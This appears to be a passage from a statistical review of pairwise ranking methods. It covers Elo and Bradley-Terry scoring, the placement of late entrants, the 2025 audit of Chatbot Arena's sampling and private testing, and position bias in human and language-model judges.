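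New items can also be linked to the older pool by too few comparisons. Suppose judges compare 50 new essays with each other many times, but the only link to the older pool is four comparisons between one new essay and one equally good old essay. The estimated gap between the two groups then has a standard error of one logit. All 50 new essays share this error, so they could be ranked almost perfectly among themselves while the whole group is placed far too high or too low. More comparisons among the new essays won't reduce the shared error.

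A change in judges or tasks is harder to detect. Suppose models X and Y tie on everyday questions, and all the votes between them come from a period when users mostly asked such questions. Users then turn to programming, where X would beat Y 70% of the time. A newcomer that is exactly as good as X at programming is compared only with Y, and wins 70% of the votes. The fit places it 0.85 logits, or about 147 Elo points, above X. More votes of the same kind would only make this lead look more certain. Comparing X again on the new tasks would correct the error, but this is impossible if the leaderboard has retired X.

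### Elo ratings under adaptive selection

The example above assumed that the opponents' ratings were fixed and correct, but in online learning systems they often aren't. Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) simulated such systems in *Keeping Elo alive*. These systems treat each question as the student's opponent, so a correct answer raises the student's rating and lowers the question's.

The simulation had 1,000 students, each giving 1,000 answers to questions from a pool of 200. True abilities and difficulties never changed. The standard step size was 0.3 logits, or about 52 Elo points. The researchers compared random with adaptive question selection, and fixed question ratings with ratings that changed after every answer. They ran each version 500 times.

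In three of the four combinations, the ratings settled close to the true values but not exactly on them. With random selection, ratings were too high for students above the average question difficulty and too low for those below it. When question ratings were fixed and the system chose questions that students should get right 70% of the time, the ratings were all slightly too low. With a target of 50%, the ratings had hardly any bias.

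These errors are small. With random selection and changing question ratings, the average bias was 0.064 logits, or about 11 Elo points. Some bias of this kind is built into Elo. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* notes that even with two players, a player's settled rating does not, on average, equal their true skill.

The variance of the ratings also depended on the context. With random selection, ratings fluctuated most for students near the average question difficulty and least for those at the extremes. Standard errors are normally largest at the extremes, because lopsided contests provide little information. A newcomer's rating may therefore stop moving while it is still imprecise, because the newcomer's results have become predictable. Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* that Elo ratings have no known error distribution,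 so there is no standard way to test whether two ratings really differ.

In the fourth combination, with adaptive selection and changing question ratings, the ratings kept spreading apart instead of settling. They spread faster with a larger step and fastest when the target was 50% correct. Bolsinova and colleagues traced this to errors in the ratings. A strong student needs hard questions, so most questions are more likely to reach that student when their ratings are too high. These questions are easier than their ratings indicate, so the student's rating rises too far. Hard questions tend to go to students whose ratings are too high. Those students fail more often than predicted, which pushes the questions' ratings up too. The spreading stopped when the researchers selected questions using true difficulty and true ability, so matching strong students with hard questions does not cause it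 on its own.

Hofman and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 200 students and 50 questions, all with ratings starting at zero. The spread of the ratings reached its true level after about a fifth of the games and then kept growing. This probably makes matters worse for a newcomer who starts at the average, because the ratings of equally strong older players have moved further from that starting point.

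The problem may be much smaller in real systems, many of which reduce the step size for questions until the questions' ratings barely move. Bolsinova and colleagues cite real data in which the standard deviation of ability rose by only about 3% over four years. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (2025) describes how the platform Prowise Learn addresses the problem more directly, by fixing the question scale to stop it drifting and adapting the step size to speed up convergence.

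Bolsinova and colleagues propose giving every student and question two ratings. Answers update the two in turn, and the system uses one rating to choose the questions that will update the other. Errors in a rating then no longer affect which opponents are chosen to update it. The ratings settled in simulation, but took about five times as long as with random selection.

### How an unlucky start misdirects a newcomer

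An adaptive scheduler needs scores to find informative pairs, but a new item has no score. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) explains how this cold-start problem can continue after the first few judgments. If a poor essay happens to be compared with other poor essays and wins, its score will be too high. The scheduler then pairs it with strong essays, which beat it easily, so those judgments add little information.

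The same thing can happen in reverse. Suppose a new essay's true score is 2 logits above average and its opponents' scores are known. It loses its first comparison, against an average essay, which happens 12% of the time. The scheduler gives it a provisional score of −2, then always picks an opponent whose score matches the new essay's latest fitted score.

| Comparison | Opponent's score | Newcomer's true chance | Result | Newcomer's score afterwards |
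|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | Loss | −2 (provisional) |
| 2 | −2 | 98% | Win | −1.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 95% | Win | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 90% | Win | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 82% | Win | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 72% | Win | 1.6 |

After five straight wins, the essay's score is still too low. Those five comparisons provided about as much information as two between evenly matched essays. The scheduler treated every pair as even, so a standard error based on the fitted scores would not have revealed the problem. The score would recover with more comparisons, but stopping after three would leave it 2.2 logits too low.

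Making the early pairs more random reduces the damage but is somewhat less efficient. De Vrindt and colleagues instead begin by pairing essays whose text a computer rates as similar, then gradually shift to pairing by score. In their simulations, this reduced the inflation of reliability and, to a limited extent, the number of judgments needed. Essays with similar wording can differ in quality, so some early pairs will still be uneven.

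### Rules for placing newcomers

Some systems try to find a newcomer's level quickly by matching it with opponents of similar rating. In *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), language models debate each other and other language models judge the debates. A newcomer debates about $\log_2 n$ opponents, 40 times each, where $n$ is the number of models then in the pool. Its first opponent is the model with the closest score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and later opponents have ratings close to its own.

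When Llama-3-70B joined nine other models, it first beat Qwen-1.5, which raised its rating above GPT-4's. It then lost to GPT-4, was compared with two more models and finished second. The early error in its rating didn't last here because its next comparison was with GPT-4.

The accuracy of a predicted starting value depends on the predictor. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, MMLU scores had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with human preferences across nine models, and 0.46 across fifteen. In Auto-Arena, a poor prediction only makes the first opponent less informative. But if Elo used the prediction as the starting rating, much of the error would last, as in the earlier example, where 45% of it remained after 20 games.

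*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He et al., 2025) describes a leaderboard that places new models by binary search. A newcomer first plays several games against the model in the middle of the ranking. Depending on the result, it next plays the middle model of the upper or lower half, and so on. The search ends when the newcomer wins about half its games against an opponent, or when fewer than three candidates remain. With ten games per round, a newcomer that would beat the middle model 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of losing most of them and going into the wrong half. A rating based on the last ten games alone would have a standard error of at least 110 Elo points.

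After placement, the leaderboard tends to pick opponents with similar ratings. Wang and colleagues found that such a rule can be too strict. In a simulation of 100 models with ratings between 400 and 1400, scores were most accurate when opponents were within about 150 points of each other. A narrower band left too few comparisons linking different parts of the scale, and a wider one wasted comparisons on predictable results.

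The researchers also replayed over a million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, adding later models with ten placement games each. Their rule began to match the site's own sampling only when the band reached about 250 points. They report the average error over all models, so the results don't show how accurately the rule scored the later models.

Extra early sampling reduces the uncertainty more directly. In the *CoArena* design, a model with no rated games is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with 396, not counting any preference for close opponents. Other models get fewer games as a result. The newcomer also plays many of its games in a short period, so its first score may reflect that period's users and tasks.

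*Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, a specification for ranking software, assigns 30% of early-round comparisons to comparing items with a changing set of reference items and 10% to comparing items far apart in the ranking. Most of the rest are between close neighbours. While any item has fewer than two comparisons, a fifth of selections must include one of the least-compared items. These shares are design choices, and the document reports no test of them on late entrants.

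### Anchors and the nearest thing to an experiment

Direct experiments on late entry are lacking, so the argument that it distorts scores relies mainly on derivations and simulations. A clean test would randomly assign items to join at the start or halfway through, then compare their scores after the same number of comparisons.

The closest substitute is a study of anchors, which are older items whose scores stay fixed while new items are compared with them. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, had 15 examiners compare 160 economics essays, about 30 times each. They then treated 20 essays from across the ranking as new. Ten of the same examiners compared each of these 10 times with anchors chosen from the other 140.

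The researchers did this four times, with anchor scores based on different amounts of the original data. The original scores of the 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.15.

| Comparisons per anchor | Reliability of the anchors | Standard deviation of the 20 returning essays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 3.26 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 2.88 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 2.23 |

The returning essays' scores were 58% more spread out than before with the least reliable anchors, but only 4% more with the most reliable ones. This was partly because the less reliable anchors' scores were themselves too spread out, and holding those scores fixed stretched the returning essays' scores too. The returning essays' typical error also fell as the anchors became more reliable, but with little or no improvement beyond a reliability of 0.80, the minimum Verhavert and colleagues recommend.

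The examiners had already seen the essays, and they worked through the four anchor sets in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The study did not repeat the comparison with other examiners. It also measured error against scores from the same judging that produced the anchors, which probably made the best anchors look a little better than they were.

Verhavert and colleagues later simulated 20 new items and 200 anchors, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. After 20 comparisons per new item, the anchored scores were more accurate than scores from semi-random pairing and had the correct spread. But the simulated anchors had exactly correct scores, so this tests only the best case. In practice, errors in the anchors' scores carry over to the new items' scores, no matter how many comparisons the new items receive.

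## What did the audit of Chatbot Arena find?

A 2025 audit found that Chatbot Arena showed some language models to voters about ten times as often as others. It had stopped showing most of its older models, usually without announcing it, and it let companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. The evidence for these practices is good, but it is much less clear how much they distorted the scores. The most disputed figure, a gain of about 100 points from private testing, depends almost entirely on an assumption about how much the tested versions really differ. Luck alone would probably add 10 to 20 points, and this gain would shrink with more votes.

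### How the site turns votes into scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform picks the two models and changes its sampling weights as models are added and retired.

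The site switched from Elo ratings to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. Arena explained that the Elo ratings had varied considerably, so it had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. This gave stable ratings but error margins that were too wide. Fitting all the votes at once also suited the site because it had the full vote history and its models mostly didn't change. The new fit counted a tie as half a win for each model.

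In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) then set out a fuller method to estimate the scores that a Bradley-Terry fit would give if every pair of models counted equally. Because the site shows some pairs more often than others, they apply the inverse-probability weights described earlier. They compute confidence intervals with a "sandwich" formula, which measures how much the votes vary instead of assuming the variation that the Bradley-Terry model implies. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

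They also proposed an adaptive rule for choosing pairs. If $n_a$ is the number of votes on pair $a$ so far, and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of its win-rate estimate per vote, the chance of showing that pair next is

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

This is the amount by which one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. It falls roughly as $n_a^{-3/2}$, so a pair with 100 votes is about 32 times as likely to be chosen as an equally variable pair with 1,000.

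Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes, then tested the adaptive rule on votes simulated from those scores. To estimate win rates to a set precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and the adaptive rule needed 4,400, or 35% fewer. To estimate scores, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and the adaptive rule needed 16,400, only 5% fewer. The rule targets each pair's win rate, but a model's score depends on its results against all its opponents, so collecting more votes on neglected pairs probably matters less for scores. A leaderboard that publishes only scores therefore gains little from this kind of adaptive sampling.

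### Who gets the votes

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 243 public models from 42 providers. They used about two million past votes, snapshots of the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, and prompts that the site had sent to models made by Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They also ran a script that collected 5,864 battles (the site's term for comparisons) between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary rivals.

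The audit used the collected battles to calculate how often each model appeared each day. The table shows the highest daily rate for six of the providers.

| Provider | Model | Battles that day with this model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private test) | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private test) | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Meta | gaia (private test) | 27 of 151 | 18% |
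| Allen AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private test) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

The samples are small, so a count of 34 in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 25% to 44%, and 5 in 151 with a rate of about 1% to 8%. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but the peak rates exaggerate the usual gap. The highest of many noisy daily rates tends to be above the true rate, especially for a company with many models. GPT-4.5 also reached its peak the day after its release.

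LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, said that it showed the best models more often because visitors want to use them, and new models more often so that their scores settle quickly. Singh and colleagues found no sign that the live site used the published adaptive rule, which favours pairs with few votes regardless of who made the models.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, uneven sampling makes some scores less precise without biasing them. With ten times as many votes, a chatbot's score has a standard error about a third as large. Singh and colleagues were more concerned about the prompts, which companies can use for training. They estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the data, OpenAI's 20.4%, the 83 open-weight models 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Chatbot Arena's operators had objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8%, and put the share at 40.9%.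 Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open, since the audit's open-weight and fully open-source categories add up to 38.6%.

To test how useful the data might be, the researchers fine-tuned a small Cohere model on three mixtures of training data and compared the resulting models with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
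|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell slightly. Prompts also recur on the site, and in the Cohere data 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The operators replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a leaderboard gain, although Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings correlate very closely with Arena's. The experiment makes it plausible that access to Arena data raises a model's score, but it doesn't measure by how many points.

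### Models that stop playing

When the operators retire a model, its old votes stay in the fit but it receives no new ones. The official list in the site's code had 47 retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and they describe all 205 as silently deprecated. But their percentages by licence type imply that about 38 of the 205 were on that list, so roughly 167 were retired without announcement.

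Open models were slightly more likely to be inactive, at 88% or 89%, compared with 80% of proprietary models. Open-weight models were much less likely to get notice. The official list covered 2.4% of them, compared with about 30% of proprietary models.

Retiring a model can distort the scores if the prompts change afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 mostly the second. When D was removed halfway, A and D ranked lower than when all four stayed, and B and C ranked higher. D missed the tasks it was good at, B and C no longer lost to it, and A, which beat D 80% of the time on the second kind of task, had fewer easy wins.

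Few real models are likely to vary that much in performance between tasks, but Arena's prompts have changed. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Nobody in this dispute measured how much that change affected the scores of retired models.

The operators had run into this problem in 2023, when they began to score two versions of GPT-4 separately. The March version, which they had retired at the end of June, scored 1201, and its replacement scored 1152. They suggested that the users might have changed, that the old version might have benefited from never meeting the newest models, or that people might simply have preferred it. They put it back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, so its high score was probably not just a result of early retirement. Few retired models get this kind of check, and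 it is impossible once a company has withdrawn the model.

Retirement also removes links between models. In another of the audit's simulations, seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450 played 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the true order when any model could be paired with any other, but it put the bottom four in the wrong order when each model could be paired only with certain opponents. Singh and colleagues present this as a risk for Arena but don't show that its real comparisons had split into separate groups. A complete split seems unlikely while successive generations of models overlap on the site, but the estimated gap between an old model and a new one may depend on a long chain of intermediate results.

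### Many private versions, one public score

LMSYS (2024) announced in March that companies could test unreleased models under anonymous labels. To find out which companies did so, Singh and colleagues had their script ask each model who it was. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for image questions. The researchers found none from academic labs. A model can be wrong about who made it, so some attributions may be mistaken.

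The researchers called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules had been public for a year and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said that Cohere itself had tested nine variants since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that companies may test several variants. So the policy allowing private testing was public, but a small lab could easily have missed that it was allowed to enter ten versions at once.

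Singh and colleagues also tried this themselves, submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. The operators were right that this is ordinary noise, but a company could still benefit from it. With margins like these, keeping the better of two identical models' scores adds about 6 points on average.

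Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, though noise could account for a good part of it.

### How much of the gain is luck?

Even when each private variant's score is a fair estimate, publishing only the highest score introduces bias. This is the optimistic selection described earlier.

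The first estimate of the gain from testing many variants, 100 points for 20 variants, did not hold up well. According to the operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the simulation behind this estimate drew numbers from a normal distribution around 1200 and plotted the highest, without fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The result therefore depended on the spread the researchers had chosen. The operators ran their own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

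In the revised version of the audit, Singh and colleagues describe a simulation that does fit the model, and they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. The revision is still inconsistent, because its summary of findings gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. Its appendix is more useful because it treats identical and differing variants separately. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, it gives a gain of 17.7 points, based on an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact formula for the highest of 50 normal draws gives about 14 points, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone adds.

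They disagree about variants that differ in quality. Suppose a company tests 27 variants, as Meta did, and publishes the one with the highest score. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The table splits the winner's expected lead over the average variant into real quality and luck, assuming both are normally distributed.

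| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Expected lead of the winner | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

As the variants differ more, the total gain grows but the part due to luck shrinks, because the best variant is more likely to score highest. With only 1,000 votes each, luck would add 22, 16 and 11 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants, as in the revised simulation, requires true scores with a standard deviation of about 26. The audit had no access to companies' private scores, so it could not measure the real spread or show that Meta published its highest scorer.

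Singh and colleagues write that selection bias remains even with unlimited votes when the variants differ. Some of the gain from choosing the best variant does remain, but that part isn't an error in the score, since the chosen variant really does win more votes. Chatbot Arena's operators argue that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

This answers the statistical complaint better than the practical one. A company that can try 27 versions will publish a better one, by Arena's standards, than an equally good company that tries one. And what Arena's voters like may not be what other users need. In April 2025 the operators said that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version Meta had customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version separately. Collecting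 more votes on the customised version would have made its score more precise, but would not have shown how voters rated the downloadable one.

The operators also argue that fresh votes quickly remove the luck. Fresh votes do reduce it, but only by dilution if the private votes stay in the fit. Suppose 27 identical variants have 3,000 votes each and the winner's score starts 13 points too high. After 2,000 fresh votes, it would still be about 8 points too high, and the error would fall to 1 point only after roughly 36,000. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the bias at once, but the score would be noisier at first.

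### What changed after the audit

The operators adopted much of what the audit proposed on transparency, but not its main proposals on private testing. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. The operators also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. They later released the code that computes the rankings, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can refit the scores.

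Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish the score of every variant it tests and to limit how many each company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw variants. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% can include a private one.

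Since September 2025, the site has marked a score as preliminary if the company tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The tag stays until the model has enough fresh votes. The operators first proposed the tag only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 votes. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but has no stated vote threshold.

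Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins in July 2025, records several changes to the scoring. On 23 July the operators introduced an improved scheme that gives battles less weight the more often they appear. They also began computing error margins with a formula instead of by resampling the votes. Chiang and colleagues had written in 2024 that they would use the sandwich formula, but the operators had used resampling until this change. The new margins were wider, which produced more ties. Arena later gave every model its own rank and a range of plausible ranks.

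Reweighting does not guarantee unbiased scores for every choice of sampling probabilities, although the current policy states that it does. It cannot make up for pairs of models that were never compared, such as a new model and one retired before the new one arrived. It also can't correct old votes for later changes in the prompts, and it may even give those votes more influence, because pairs that include a retired model tend to have few votes.

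The mix of prompts changed again in May 2026, when the operators began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. These chats have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. The operators also found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat, and added a term to the fit for each. In July 2026 they limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, which shows that they can discard older votes.

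*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026) checks whether a published lead is larger than hidden selection among an assumed number of private variants could plausibly produce. A lead that fails the check may still be real, and failing is not evidence that the company did any hidden testing. The check doesn't require the private scores, but its result depends on the assumed number of variants, and Arena does not require companies to disclose the actual number.

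## Does an item's place in the pair change the judgment?

Position affects the judgments of both people and language models. In ordinary votes on Chatbot Arena the effect is probably no more than about 0.1 logits, but some language-model judges favour one place by more than 2 logits. The effect does little harm to a ranking if every item appears equally often in both places, but much more if an item's place depends on how well it is doing, which can easily happen when software chooses the pairs.

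### A position term in the model

Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1977 to allow for order within a pair. In the version used by Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, the log-odds that item $i$ beats item $j$ are

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j + a\,b$$

where $a$ is 1 if $i$ appears first and −1 if it appears second, and $b$ is the position effect. A positive $b$ favours whichever item comes first. The fit gains one equation, which sets the total number of wins by first-shown items equal to the number the model predicts.

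Suppose A's true score is 1 logit above B's and $b$ is 0.5. A wins 82% of comparisons when it appears first and 62% when it appears second. If A always appears first, a fit that ignores order estimates the gap at 1.5 logits. If A appears first half the time, it wins 72% overall and the estimated gap is 0.94. Balancing the order therefore removes most of the error but leaves the estimate slightly too low. The logistic curve flattens towards the top, so A gains less from appearing first than it loses from appearing second.

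Cai and colleagues prove that balanced data always shrink a true gap in this way but never reverse the order of two items. For small gaps, the estimate is the true gap divided by $\cosh^2(b/2)$, which makes it 6% too small when $b$ is 0.5 and 58% too small when $b$ is 2.

They also prove that balanced data generally do not fit the Bradley-Terry model if the analyst ignores the position effect. Suppose $b$ is 2, A is one logit above B, and B is one logit above C. The balanced log-odds are then 0.45 for A over B and 0.45 for B over C, so the model requires 0.90 for A over C, but the actual value is 1.05. A strong position effect can therefore make the model misspecified even if the judge's underlying preferences fit it perfectly.

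### When the scheduler decides which item comes first

Software that stores each comparison as "new item against old item" may also display it in that order. If new items always appear first and $b$ is 0.5, their scores will be about 87 Elo points too high relative to those of old items.

Showing the current leader first can turn early luck into a lasting lead. Suppose two essays are equally good, and the one with more wins so far always appears first. The leader wins 62% of the later comparisons, so it will probably stay ahead. The fitted gap will then approach 0.5 logits instead of zero.

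An adaptive rule can also choose the order of the items in a pair. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, collected verdicts from 15 language models on every pair in both orders, then let adaptive rules pick from the ordered pairs. A rule that selects for uncertain outcomes may put the weaker item in the favoured position, since this brings the odds closer to even. This is harmless if the fitted model includes a position term, but refitting the data without one will underestimate the gaps in strength between items.

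Cai and colleagues show that an analyst can separate position from quality afterwards only if the comparisons link all the items and contain at least one loop whose order labels do not add up to zero. Each step round a loop is labelled +1 if the item it starts from appeared first and −1 if it appeared second. A single pair judged in both orders meets the loop condition, because its labels add up to 2. But if every comparison has a new essay on the left and an old one on the right, every loop adds up to zero, and an analyst cannot tell whether the new essays are better or the judges favour the left.

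A loop of three items never adds up to zero, so it always allows an estimate of $b$, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the Bradley-Terry model fails. In the earlier three-item example, A beat B 5–1, B beat C 5–1 and A beat C 3–2. Suppose the first-named item always appeared first. A fit with a position term matches all three results exactly by setting $b$ to 2.8 logits, and it ranks C at the top and A at the bottom. The ordinary fit gives the opposite ranking. Judging some of the pairs in both orders would show which ranking is right.

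### Randomising, swapping and modelling

The table compares the remedies in the example with a true gap of 1 and a position effect of 0.5.

| Method | Judgments per 100 pairs | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 100 | 1.5 |
| A always second | 100 | 0.5 |
| Random order, no position term | 100 | 0.94 |
| Both orders, disagreements count as ties | 200 | 0.94 |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 200 | 2.0 |
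| Random order with a position term | 100 | 1.0 |

Randomising the order within each pair stops an item's place from depending on the item and requires no extra comparisons, although some imbalance remains by chance. An essay with ten comparisons might appear first in seven of them, which would raise its score by about 0.2 logits. This is small relative to the score's standard error, which is at least 0.63 logits. Balancing how often each item appears first and second removes the error from chance imbalance as well.

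Swapping means asking for a verdict in both orders. Unlike randomising, it shows which verdicts depend on the order, but the analyst still has to decide what to do with them. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the common practice of recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, instead average the model's probabilities for each choice across the two orders.

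If the two judgments are independent, dropping the disagreements cancels the position effect exactly but doubles the estimated gap to 2 logits, because each remaining result combines two judgments that agree. A then wins both 51% of the time and loses both 7% of the time, so the odds among the remaining pairs are 7.4 to 1. Two judgments by the same judge on the same texts are rarely independent, so the inflation in practice will differ.

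If a judge gives graded verdicts on a pair in both orders, its preference can be separated from the effect of position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is whichever answer comes first. Half the difference between the scores from the two orders measures the preference, and half their sum measures the position effect. For a DeepSeek judge, the average position effect was 0.33 points towards the second answer, compared with an average preference of 0.52 points between the answers.

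Adding a position term to the model recovers the correct gap between two items even when the order is unbalanced, provided that the data show which item came first and the order varies enough. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes standard software that can fit this term. The usual version assumes that the position effect is the same for every pair, which may be unrealistic. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) lets the effect vary with the strength of the items.

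### How much position affects people

In the Chatbot Arena records that Cai and colleagues used, answer A received 2,771 human votes and answer B received 2,659. A's share was 51%, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. If the site assigned the sides at random, the position effect is unlikely to be much above 0.1 logits. In PandaLM, where answers originally appeared in only one order, the split was 398 to 444, and either position or quality could explain the imbalance.

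Paid crowd workers may be more susceptible, because some answer carelessly to finish quickly. Market researchers have known about position bias since at least R. L. Day's 1969 article on paired product tests. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, developed a model called factorBT that lets workers differ in how strongly they react to position:

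$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = g_k\,\sigma(\lambda_i - \lambda_j) + (1-g_k)\,\sigma(x\,r_k)$$

The model assumes that worker $k$ judges by quality with probability $g_k$ and otherwise responds to the layout. The variable $x$ is 1 if item $i$ is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $r_k$ is the worker's preference for the left. The model can also include other irrelevant features, such as a page's background design.

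factorBT describes a different fault from the one in Davidson and Beaver's model. Suppose a worker ignores quality a fifth of the time and then always picks the left item. An item that should win 99% of its comparisons wins only 79% when it is on the right. With a position effect of 0.5 logits, it would still win 98%. factorBT therefore seems better suited to careless workers, and a position term to attentive judges with a slight preference for one side.

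Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on 13,856 judgments by 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read. They then added simulated workers who always chose the left passage, up to one for every real worker, and only factorBT's accuracy stayed stable. FactorBT was also the most accurate method before any simulated workers were added, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias too. Bugakova and colleagues did not report how large that bias was.

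They also had 194 workers compare the first page of Google results with the fifth page from Yandex, the company that employed the researchers. The researchers then added more and more workers who always chose the left page, and only factorBT and the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit kept Google ahead throughout. In a second test, half of the added workers always chose the left page and half always chose Yandex. Only factorBT and CrowdBT, which models workers' reliability but not position, gave the correct result, and CrowdBT was more stable.

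An individual worker's bias is harder to measure. In a simulation with about 40 answers per worker, the estimated item scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores. The estimates of workers' reactions to the two irrelevant features had correlations of only about 0.5 with the true reactions.

### Effects that carry over to the next judgment

A judgment can also depend on what the judge saw before. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites evidence that performing one place later raises a figure skater's percentile by 2% on average. Other studies found that court judges and loan reviewers tended to decide the opposite way from their previous decision. In other settings, ratings drift towards the previous rating. Random ordering makes the judging fair on average, but a skater who draws an early place is still at a disadvantage in that competition.

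These studies examine ratings or decisions on single cases. Carry-over may be weaker in pairwise judging, where the judge always has another item for reference, but someone who has chosen the essay on the left four times in a row might still feel that the one on the right is due.

Tournament designers can equalise carry-over in advance. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) reviews round-robin schedules that do this while also controlling home and away games. An adaptive scheduler can't fix the whole sequence in advance, and it may show a new item to the same judge many times in a row. Spacing out these appearances would probably help. Language models avoid the problem if they receive each pair in a separate request, because they then have no record of earlier pairs.

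### How often language models change their verdicts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every language-model judge it tested, and most of the judges favoured the first answer. More recent studies still find that small models change many of their verdicts when the answers swap places.

| Study | Judges | Pairs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
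| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) | Llama 3 8B | 1,120 | 76% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 1,120 | 44% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1,120 | 25% |
| Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?* | Four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 534 from JudgeBench | 32–50% |
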